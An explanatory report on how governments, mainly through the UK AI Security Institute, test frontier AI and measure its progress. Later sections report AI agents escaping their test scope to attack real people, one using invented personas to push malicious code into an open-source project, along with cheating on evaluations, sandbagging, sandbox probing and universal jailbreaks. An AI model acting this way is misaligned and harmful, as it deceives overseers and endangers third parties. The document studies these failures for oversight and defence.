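# How governments track the pace of frontier AI, prepare safeguards and fund provably bounded systems

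## What do governments need to know about frontier AI, and why is it hard for them to know it?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models can do many kinds of work, such as writing text, programming, answering scientific questions or operating a computer, whereas a specialised model might only play chess or read X-rays. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build frontier models. Governments have to decide what rules to set for them, what defences to prepare and what public money to spend, but they usually learn what a model can do after its developer has. Since 2023, some governments have set up public bodies to test the models, begun to prepare safeguards against harm, and funded research into AI systems that come with a mathematical proof of how they will behave.

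A government that wants to understand frontier AI has to keep learning about new models, because what it knew about last year's is only a partial guide. OpenAI's GPT-5 was one of the leading models of 2025. By June 2026, *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order*, a bulletin from the law firm Steptoe to its clients, described Anthropic's newly launched Claude Fable 5 as the most capable model on the market.

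### Why nobody can read a model's abilities from its design

Programmers write ordinary software as instructions that other programmers can read to work out what the program will do, but nobody writes down the abilities of a frontier model. Its developer trains a neural network, a very large mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights, on examples of text, images or sound. Whenever the output misses the target, the training procedure changes the weights slightly to bring the next output closer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, the first stage of training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The developer then refines the model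 for particular uses, alternating between further training and tests until the results are good enough.

The training target is much narrower than what the developer wants. A language model may learn by predicting the next word in a passage, while the company hopes for an assistant that gives accurate and useful answers, and these aims only partly overlap. What the model learns is spread across the whole network, and researchers often cannot trace how a given question led to a given answer. Developers cannot always predict how a newly trained model will behave, so they test it to find out.

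A model's ability at one task also does not reliably indicate its ability at another. On evidence up to December 2025, Bengio and colleagues report that some systems solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level, while leading systems still struggled to count the objects in a picture. Standard tests can also miss errors. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers retrained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The retrained models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a conspiracy theory or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard tests stayed close to those of more reliable models. An official who wants to know whether a model could help somebody make a pathogen cannot look up the answer in a design document, so somebody has to test the model, which takes access, skill and time.

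### Why the developer knows first

The company has all three. After the first training run, it refines the model, tests it internally and often has its own staff use it before the public release. During that time, outsiders see only what the company chooses to show them. Given how long these stages take, the company's lead over outsiders can plausibly run to months. The lead does not end at release, because work on a successor may be under way by then. Bengio and colleagues point out that leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything they offer to the public.

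Besides the test scores, the developer knows which data went into training, what safety problems came up and how it dealt with them. Companies keep much of this to themselves, partly for good reasons: to protect intellectual property, keep a commercial advantage and secure the model. But the missing details can matter a great deal for safety. Researchers have shown, for instance, that removing certain material from the training data can stop a model from acquiring knowledge about biological threats, and an auditor who cannot see the data cannot tell whether a company has removed that material.

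Outsiders cannot solve this problem by building a comparable model, because developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Bengio and colleagues estimate that this cost has grown by a factor of about 3.5 a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

The gap affects public decisions. In 2025, several companies tested new models before release and could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. The companies released them with additional safeguards. That may well have been the right decision, but the companies made it themselves, and most people would consider it a matter of national security.

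The information gap has narrowed in some areas. Researchers can study open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained weights, far more closely than models they can only reach through a company's website. Several jurisdictions have also introduced requirements to disclose safety practices or report incidents, but it is too early to know how much governments will learn from them.

### Collingridge's dilemma

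It would matter less that governments learn late if acting late were easy. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained why it generally is not. While a technology is young, people can still change its course fairly easily, but they do not yet know what harm it will do, so they have little reason to choose one course over another. By the time the harm is plain, firms have invested in the technology, users depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. This problem is now known as Collingridge's dilemma.

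Frontier AI makes both sides of the dilemma worse. The best systems improve markedly from month to month, while a major law takes years to draft, negotiate and bring into force, so the technology may have changed by the time the law applies. For example, some rules apply to models whose training used more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since found that they can also improve performance by using more computing power when the model answers a question, which such a threshold does not count.

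Meanwhile, models quickly become hard to correct or withdraw. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall them. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers, it can still change or withdraw it, but hospitals, banks and schools may be running services on it, and these would all be disrupted at once. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice of whether to act before the evidence is firm. It is largely Collingridge's problem on a shorter timescale.

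### A proposal to measure and monitor

One way out is to get the knowledge earlier, while AI is still easy to steer. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) cites Collingridge early on and proposes that governments build a permanent capacity to do this. Jess Whittlestone was then at the University of Cambridge and Jack Clark at Anthropic, the kind of company that governments would be measuring. They compare such monitoring to inflation figures and traffic counts, which governments collect routinely and would find it hard to work without. For AI, governments had mostly called experts together when a question came up, which Whittlestone and Clark thought was too slow and haphazard.

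They distinguish measurement from monitoring. Measurement means gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something. It begins with deciding what one needs to know, such as how well a system does a particular task, how fast companies are adopting it, or what might be possible in two to five years. The next step is to find out whether a suitable test exists or somebody has to create one. Monitoring means repeating the measurement over time so that officials can see change.

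Their example is facial recognition. In 2018 the academic project Gender Shades found that commercial systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types, and IBM updated its product in response. The following year the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested more than a hundred systems and found significant differences between demographic groups. These measurements were valuable, but each covered only one point in time. Companies keep updating their systems with new data, so a good result in March is weak evidence about the same product in October. With monitoring, a government would have run such tests continuously.

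Repeated measurements also let governments compare how quickly different capabilities improve. If AI tools for attacking computer systems improved faster than tools for defending them, a government that tracked both could put more money into defence before the gap became dangerous. Whittlestone and Clark also suggested tracking who uses large amounts of computing power, because it was a fair guide to how capable a language model would be.

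They were more confident about foresight than later evidence warrants. They cited "scaling laws", regularities that link a model's performance to its size and the computing power and data used to train it, as a sign that aspects of future progress are predictable. Scaling laws help predict performance in general, but they are much less useful for predicting whether the next model will have one particular dangerous skill, which a security official is likely to ask about. Bengio and colleagues found that developers themselves cannot always foresee which capabilities will emerge.

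Whittlestone and Clark wanted the core of this work done inside government, with universities and firms as contractors, because officials close to policymakers are more likely to measure what policy needs. The work would also train public servants to understand the technology and advise other departments. A government that owns its datasets and tools can apply them to new questions without depending on a supplier. They also worried that industry would otherwise shape the standards by which its own AI is assessed. They recognized that a government could set up a measurement body with no connection to decision-makers, so they recommended small pilot projects, each tied to a need that some part of government had already stated.

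Whittlestone and Clark expected governments to examine commercially available products and expressly did not ask for privileged access to companies' internal information. A government that fully followed their proposal would have known much more about AI in use, but would still have first seen each frontier model on the day of its public release.

### Three forecasts and what became of them

Whittlestone and Clark ended with three forecasts of what would happen if governments did not build this capacity. The forecasts are hard to score strictly because some governments began building it two years later, but events since 2021 are relevant to all three.

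They expected companies to deploy AI that harms other people, and governments to lack the tools to respond. Much of this has happened. Bengio and colleagues describe well-documented harm to people from AI-generated intimate images made without their consent, and find that it is still unclear how far existing liability law can deal with AI-related harm. Poor measurement is only part of the cause, because competition between companies and unsettled law would have produced some of the same harm even if governments had been well informed.

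They also expected the information gap to widen until a release surprised policymakers and led to hurried, imprecise lawmaking. The nearest case so far came in June 2026. Three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the US government issued an export control directive that suspended access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'*, the concern seems to have been a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safety restrictions, and Anthropic objected that nobody had shown it evidence of a broad one. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the company announced on 30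 June that the controls had been relaxed.

A rule about nationality is a blunt response to a flaw in a model's safeguards, and its quick reversal suggests haste. But the rule was an export control directive, not a new law, and it fits the forecast well only if the model's abilities or weaknesses surprised the officials concerned. If government testers had already examined Fable 5, the episode would be better evidence of disagreement over risk than of ignorance.

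The remaining forecast was that private money would fill the gap, with companies paying for measurement schemes that suited their commercial interests. Something close to this has happened, since companies now do much of the measuring themselves. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models, and Bengio and colleagues find no established mechanism for checking a developer's judgement of acceptable risk before release. This evidence does not show that commercial interests have biased the results, or that companies have captured the outside bodies that test models, so this forecast is the least settled of the three.

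### Where the United Kingdom started

The British case shows how little governments had to work with. In the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, published in May 2024, the institute's chair recalled that when he arrived in June 2023, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had one AI researcher, who was the Secretary of State's adviser on AI policy. The chair had an interest in making the starting point look low, and his count covers only one department and leaves out the intelligence agencies. Even so, this was the department responsible for AI, two years after Whittlestone and Clark made their proposal and more than six months after ChatGPT appeared. By the time he wrote, the institute had recruited over 30 technical researchers and tested a frontier model before its release. It has since passed 100 technical staff.

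Despite that growth, not everyone is convinced that the state is catching up. NDTV's *AI Advancing Too Fast?* reports a January 2026 *Guardian* interview with David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's publicly funded Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). He saw a gap between the public sector and AI companies in their understanding of coming breakthroughs. He thought it realistic that within five years machines would do most economically valuable tasks better and more cheaply than people, and he warned that "we may not have time to get ahead of it from a safety perspective".

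This is one expert's judgement, and he gave no measurement of the gap. Dalrymple also leads a research programme, Safeguarded AI, which has a stronger case for funding the more urgent the problem looks. According to the Indian newspaper Mint's account of the interview, he said that governments cannot assume advanced AI systems are reliable, and that the science to make them reliable will probably not arrive in time under present economic pressure. He thought the next best course was to control and limit the damage. These remarks are harder to attribute to self-interest, because they are a considerable concession from someone whose programme set out to obtain mathematical guarantees.

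A government in this position has three tasks. It has to anticipate what models will be able to do, by testing them itself and tracking how fast they improve. It has to prepare safeguards early, because one that takes two years to put in place is of little use if the ability it guards against arrives in one. And for uses such as running an electricity grid, where good test results may not be enough, it can try to have systems built that people can trust because of a proof.

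## How does a government institute test a frontier model?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the hacking abilities of AI models since 2023. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, AISI tested how well the model could attack computer networks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the results. The work followed the usual stages of a capability evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do rather than what its developer allows it to do.

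### Choosing the threat and writing the tasks

Nobody can test everything a general-purpose model might do, so testers start with the harms they fear most. In its first year AISI chose to test for cyber-attacks, chemical and biological misuse, and AI agents that act on their own, and it also examined safeguards and effects on society. Many of these are matters of national security, where AISI thinks a state body has expertise and information that other testers lack. It has concentrated on models likely to match or beat the best existing ones. To test them before release, it needs their developers to give it access, and according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, AISI reportedly did not get access to several new models in September 2026.

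The testers then turn the threat into tasks whose results they can check. The simplest cyber test is a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the tester hides a short piece of text, the flag, in a computer system with a known weakness. A model that returns the flag has normally found and exploited the weakness. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on AISI's expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

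Each challenge tests one skill, whereas a real attacker has to carry out dozens of steps in sequence. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a cyber range (a simulated corporate network) on which a model can attempt a whole attack. The attack has 32 steps, from a first look around the network to full control of it. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish the attack.

Human working time makes a score meaningful to people outside the field because it indicates how much skilled labour the model could replace, but measuring it takes a lot of work. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that the institute had timed experts on just over a third of the tasks in its suite of shorter cyber tests. For the rest it relied on experts' estimates, which can be too high or too low. It had only a few timings for the six longest tasks, which matter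 most for judging the newest models.

Testers also have to keep the tasks secret. If they publish a task, its text may end up in the training data of a later model, which could then recall the answer instead of working it out. AISI spent thousands of hours building its first test suites, so replacing leaked tasks would take a lot of work. But outsiders cannot check secret tasks for mistakes.

### Elicitation and the run itself

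Elicitation means getting a model's best performance in a test by using tools, instructions, computing budget and repeated attempts. Testers have to try hard because the government wants to know what a determined attacker could get the model to do. AISI can have the developer's cyber classifiers, which are filters that detect and block hacking, switched off for its tests. With them on, a failed attack might only show that the filters work.

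The computing budget can greatly change the result. Testers measure it in tokens, the word fragments a language model reads and writes. On The Last Ones, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit. AISI caps the shorter tasks at 2.5 million tokens, which it knows is low, to compare new and old models on equal terms. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under this cap, and it also solved the sixth every time when AISI removed the cap.

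A language model by itself only produces text. To run it as an agent, testers connect it to a program, called a scaffold, that carries out its commands on a computer and returns the output. The model might list the machines on the network, try to log in to one of them, read the error message and try something else. This continues until it finishes the task or uses up its budget. The computer is a sandbox, isolated from the testers' other systems.

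Much of this machinery is the same from one test to the next, so AISI built reusable software for it. The software, *Inspect*, which AISI develops with Meridian Labs, has four main kinds of component: a dataset of tasks, an agent that works on them, tools that let the agent do things such as run commands, and a scorer that marks the outcome. A tester may need little more than a dataset and a scorer for a set of written questions, but adds an agent and its tools for a network attack. Inspect comes with over 200 ready-made evaluations. AISI made it open source in May 2024, so universities, companies and other governments can run the same tests. In June 2026, AISI added a playbook of its engineering methods.

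### Scoring and reporting

A scorer can check a flag automatically, and on the range it can count the steps completed. Written answers are harder to mark. Testers can pay experts or use a second model to mark them, but that model makes mistakes, and AISI has developed a statistical framework for checking such automatic graders. Testers also read transcripts of what the agent did, because a score doesn't show whether the agent solved the task as intended. A single run can produce far more text than testers can reasonably read, so AISI has released two tools, Inspect Scout and Transect, for finding the parts that need attention.

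Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, which it did in 3 of its 10 runs. On average it completed 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, AISI's findings inform policy decisions and its daily dealings with AI companies, national security partners and other countries. AISI also works on cyber risks with the National Cyber Security Centre, which publishes advice for businesses.

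The wording of such a report matters as much as the score. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended networks once given access. The range had no defenders and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended organisation. A minister who heard only that an AI system had taken over a corporate network would have got a much more alarming picture.

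### What ten runs can establish

In May 2026 AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs. Ten runs are too few to conclude that the model had become twice as good within weeks.

Suppose the model has a fixed probability *p* of finishing the attack in each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of exactly *k* successes in ten runs is C(10, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(10 − *k*), where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of ten. An exact 95% interval leaves out the values of *p* that would make the observed result too unlikely. For 3 successes, the lower end is about 7%, the *p* at which 3 or more successes would happen 2.5% of the time. The upper end is about 65%, the *p* at which 3 or fewer would happen 2.5% of the time. The same calculation for 6 successes gives 26% to 88%.

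| Version of Mythos Preview | Runs finished | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 30% | about 7% to 65% |
| May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 60% | about 26% to 88% |

The intervals overlap widely, but that does not quite settle whether the versions differ, so it is better to compare them directly. Together, the two versions succeeded in 9 of 20 runs. If they were equally good, the newer one would get 6 or more of those 9 successes by chance about 18% of the time, and a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 37% of the time. These runs alone therefore do not establish an improvement.

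These results do not rule out an improvement either. One is likely, because the newer version also finished 3 of 10 runs on a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before. But to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 60% at the usual significance level, AISI would need roughly 42 runs of each version. At 100 million tokens a run, that is up to 4.2 billion tokens per version.

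For some decisions, the exact success rate hardly matters. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that a success proves the model has an ability, at least in the setting of the test. An attacker may also be able to try again, and five independent attempts with a 30% chance of success each give an 83% chance of at least one success. Failures are much weaker evidence, because a model that fails all ten runs could still have a true success rate of up to 31%.

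### Stopping a test early

Runs are expensive, so testers should not waste them on questions they have already answered. But most evaluations fix the number of runs in advance and repeat every task equally often. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Toby Pilditch of AISI proposes using the results as they come in to decide how many runs each task needs. AISI has released a tool called optstop that does this within Inspect.

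The tool described in AISI's *Optimal stopping* keeps a running estimate of the model's performance and a credible interval, the range in which the true value probably lies. It does this for repetitions of a single task and for groups of tasks. For a group, a statistical model combines the evidence while allowing some tasks to be harder than others. Sampling stops when the interval is narrow enough or has stopped changing. Otherwise, the test runs to its full planned length.

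If a model carries out a dangerous task once in a hundred attempts, a tester who stops after ten attempts will miss this ability about 90% of the time. For this reason, optstop requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%.

In AISI's trials on public benchmarks, including sets of mathematics and science questions, optstop saved between 57% and 97% of the planned runs without affecting the score estimates. The saving depends on how many runs were originally planned. On The Last Ones, ten runs left so much uncertainty that there was little to cut. The main benefit for such a test would be indirect, since testers could use the computing time saved on easy measurements for more runs of the difficult ones. AISI suggests that testers first try the tool on finished evaluations, then have it report what it would have saved on a new one before allowing it to stop runs.

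### A question set: DualChem

Question sets are much cheaper to run than simulated attacks. In October 2026 the company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that it developed with the US government's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The government chose chemistry. The questions cover "dual-use" knowledge, which can serve both legitimate research and weapons. Experts compiled them, doctoral-level reviewers checked them, and Scale withheld the data so that models could not be trained on it.

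FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that about 30 frontier models generally answered half of the 600 questions correctly, and the best answered about 67%. Chance affects these scores much less than it affects results from ten network attacks. If we treat the questions as a random sample of such problems, the 95% margin of error around 67% is about 4 percentage points either way.

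The harder problem is interpreting the score. Scale's researchers wanted to know the "uplift" a novice gets, meaning how much more the person can do with the model than without it. Measuring uplift requires watching people attempt the task, because 600 answers from a model don't show what a novice could do with them. Somebody who gets a correct answer about a chemical procedure may still be unable to carry it out, or may not recognise the third of the answers that are wrong.

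### A trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in a physical laboratory on whether language models help novices do biology tasks. The researchers worked mainly at Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, rather than for a government, but a health or security ministry would need the same kind of evidence. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, with the safety classifiers off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without guidance on tasks resembling the steps needed to produce a virus from its genetic sequence.

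Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial provides little evidence about whether AI helped people complete the sequence. The 95% interval for the ratio between the groups' success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The researchers had planned for 40.4% of the AI group and 18.8% of the internet group to succeed. With the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

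The partial results were more favourable to the AI. Its users did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps monitored, a larger share of them reached the step. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned beforehand, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. These figures fit a modest benefit best, but they are also consistent with no benefit.

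Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone. Novices may also miss a model's mistakes that an expert would catch, which would explain why models that do very well on biology questions helped so little in the lab. But 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine, so more practised users might have got more help from the model. The trial is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, which are considerably stronger.

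### Testing the safeguards

AISI tests a model's safeguards separately from its capabilities, because a capable model may still be hard to misuse if its safeguards hold. Its staff try to get the model to help with requests its developer wants it to refuse. BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards* summarises the results for models released up to October 2025. AISI found a universal jailbreak, a method that works across many kinds of harmful request, for every frontier model it tested. Some newer models took far more time and expertise to jailbreak.

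Every model failed eventually, so a pass-or-fail result would have hidden the improvement. The effort required to get past a safeguard is a more useful measure, because one that holds off an amateur for weeks may prevent most misuse even if a specialist team can defeat it. DualChem found that models often recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose and answered it anyway, and that they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low.

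### Results that are too low

Weak elicitation is the most common reason testers underestimate a model. The remedies are larger budgets, better tools and more attempts, and AISI has published a protocol for elicitation experiments. Even so, a failure shows only that these testers did not get the result with this set-up. The first version of Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, a range meant to test attacks on industrial control systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. AISI therefore learned little about how the model would handle the industrial part.

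A more troubling possibility is that the model recognises it is being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness. Such a model could perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave better than it would elsewhere. Testers try to remove clues that reveal the test, but this is difficult. In April 2026 AISI put an agent built with the open-source software OpenClaw in a sandbox and took steps to hide from the agent where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, worked out who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

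AISI has also compared ten methods for detecting sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately underperforms on a test. Testers can check a model's written reasoning for signs that it has identified a task as a possible test, or vary the clues that suggest a test and see whether its behaviour changes. Neither approach can prove that a model is performing as well as it can, since it may detect a test without its written reasoning showing this.

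### Results that are too high

Keeping questions secret is the main defence against leaked answers, which inflate scores, but it does not stop a model from finding a shortcut during the test. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that gets the flag by an unintended route has not shown the skill the challenge was meant to measure, though it may have shown another skill that worries the tester just as much. Reading the transcripts helps testers tell these cases apart.

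Artificial settings can also make a task easier than it would be in practice. The Last Ones had no defenders, and in the biology trial the researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials. Sceptics quoted in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* argue that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. This is a fair warning against treating test scores as forecasts, but it is weak evidence about ability, because safeguards or a lack of willing attackers could equally explain why no catastrophe occurred. AISI is responding to the lack of realism by building harder ranges with active monitoring and live responses to intrusion.

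Making a test more realistic brings a danger of its own, as AISI discovered that summer.

### The incident of July 2026

On the morning of 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The institute had been comparing two cyber ranges by running seven models on them, for a total of 122 runs. To see what the models could do at their best, it had given them live internet access and had the developers' cyber classifiers switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes what staff found when they investigated the traffic.

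In 10 of the 122 runs, agents went beyond the test and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, in 1 of its 35 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

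These counts do not give a reliable rate of misbehaviour. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts for others to use, and later agents found and used them. The runs therefore lacked the independence assumed in the calculation for The Last Ones. A single agent also took most of the actions in one sustained effort.

AISI had made several mistakes. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and it was not watching the runs live. It had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier, weaker models and did not reconsider in time. But these mistakes do not fully explain the agent's behavior, because in some runs it behaved this way despite having the instructions it needed to solve the task properly.

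The staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. AISI then paused its riskiest cyber tests and promised three changes. It had made them by 1 October 2026 with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI now controls internet access more tightly, and testers must justify granting it. Software now monitors evaluations as they run and can flag or block actions outside their scope. Test designers must assume that a model may exceed its instructions, limit in advance what it could do, and check that the task has a legitimate solution. These changes allowed AISI to resume most of its testing.

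### Did the model think it was all a simulation?

The incident also raised a question about evaluation awareness. If Mythos 5 believed that the maintainer was part of the test, its behaviour might be poor evidence of how it would treat people it knew to be real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues examined this for AISI by recreating the evaluation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 did often reason that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people.

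In one variation, the researchers edited the model's summary of its work so far to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The attacks did not become less frequent, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. Since this evidence did not reduce the attacks, the model's stated belief that it was in a simulation looks more like an excuse for them than the reason. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

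AISI soon applied what it had learned to GPT-6 Astra, which it tested before OpenAI released the model in September 2026. The tests ran in a simulation with no access to live systems and with the cyber classifiers off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack on software outside the permitted scope in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra still carried out such attacks occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to state the limits plainly. AISI names awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of these figures, and notes that OpenAI's standard safeguards should block such attacks in ordinary use. It thinks testers can find many more failures by building on past incidents in this way, but they also need to spot failures that no earlier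 model has shown, which AISI regards as an urgent and unsolved problem.

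## How is the pace of progress measured, and how far can the figures be trusted?

Measuring how fast AI is improving requires comparing models released years apart, which is difficult with ordinary test scores. On a hard test, old models get almost nothing right and new ones almost everything, so few tests are useful for both. A rise from 40% to 60% may also represent more progress on one test than on another.

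METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, proposed using human working time as a common unit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, which AISI has since adopted for its cyber tests. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, METR has about 30 staff and gets most of its funding from private philanthropy. It accepts free computing credits from the major AI companies, but no money.

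### From timed tasks to a time horizon

METR first times people on its tasks. For the 2025 study, professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity spent 2,529 hours on more than 800 attempts. The easiest tasks take seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. One of the hardest, making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster, takes eight hours. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which limits the influence of one very slow person. It had no human timings for 21 of the tasks and used researchers' estimates instead.

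AI agents then attempt every task about eight times. They succeed less often as the tasks get longer, and METR describes the decline with a logistic curve:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the task's length in human time, and METR fits *h* and *β* to each model's results. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. *β* describes how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a high *β* completes nearly every task shorter than its horizon and fails at nearly every longer one, while a low *β* means the chance falls gradually. Setting *p* to 80% gives the 80% horizon, which is *h* / 4^(1/*β*).

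The horizon measures task difficulty, though people often mistake it for the time an AI agent can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

The last step is to plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. On this scale, a straight line means the horizon doubles at regular intervals. Kwa and colleagues' line ran from GPT-2 in 2019, with a horizon of 2 seconds, to OpenAI's o3 in 2025, with a horizon of 110 minutes. They estimated a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

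### A worked case: Claude Opus 4.5

On its original tasks, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, or 4 hours and 49 minutes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes. The ratio between these figures is 10.7, which makes *β* equal to ln 4 / ln 10.7, or about 0.58. Each time the task length doubles, the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) fall by a third. The curve then gives these chances:

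| Task length in human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 91% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 24 hours | 28% |

Opus 4.5's success rate falls unusually slowly as tasks get longer. The models that Kwa and colleagues tested had 80% horizons four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, and at a ratio of five the odds of success fall by about 45% with each doubling of task length. Opus 4.5 was much better than older models at long tasks, but its 80% horizon of 27 minutes was about the same as theirs. A manager who could accept one failure in five would have had little reason to give it longer tasks than its predecessors.

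METR found that GPT-5, on tasks close to its horizon, always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The percentages are therefore not the odds of success on each task, and trying again helps less than the curve suggests. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explores a simpler model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of the task. This model would give Opus 4.5 an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, more than three times the measured one. One likely reason for the difference is that tasks of the same length vary a lot in how hard they are for AI.

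The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is too low a bar, since unreliability is the main weakness of these systems. This is a good objection to reading a horizon as the length of work one can safely hand over to an AI system. But METR can't simply publish a 99% horizon, because extending the Opus 4.5 curve that far gives about 7 seconds, a figure that a few faulty tasks could change completely.

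### What a doubling time means

With a doubling time of *d* months, the horizon after *m* months is:

horizon = starting horizon × 2^(*m* / *d*)

Small differences in the doubling time *d* soon produce large differences in the projected time horizon. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete 16-minute cyber tasks with 80% reliability. If that horizon doubled every 8 months, the leading model a year later would manage 45-minute tasks; if it doubled every 4.7 months, 94-minute tasks. After two years, the horizon would have grown 8-fold at the first rate and about 34-fold at the second.

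| Series | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, cyber, November 2025 estimate | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, cyber, February 2026 estimate | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| METR, software, since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| METR, software, since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| METR, software, since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

The METR rows come from one set of estimates, published in January 2026, and differ only in the starting date, so a quoted doubling time is incomplete without the period it covers.

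### The Frontier AI Trends Report

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, was the institute's first public account of the trends in its own tests. It covers two years of work on more than 30 models.

| Test | Earlier models | 2025 models |
|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level cyber tasks | under 9% (late 2023) | about 50% |
| Software tasks of at least an hour | under 5% (late 2023) | over 40% |
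| Simplified self-replication tasks | under 5% (early 2023) | over 60% |
| Open-ended biology questions | below PhD-level experts (2022) | up to 60% above them |

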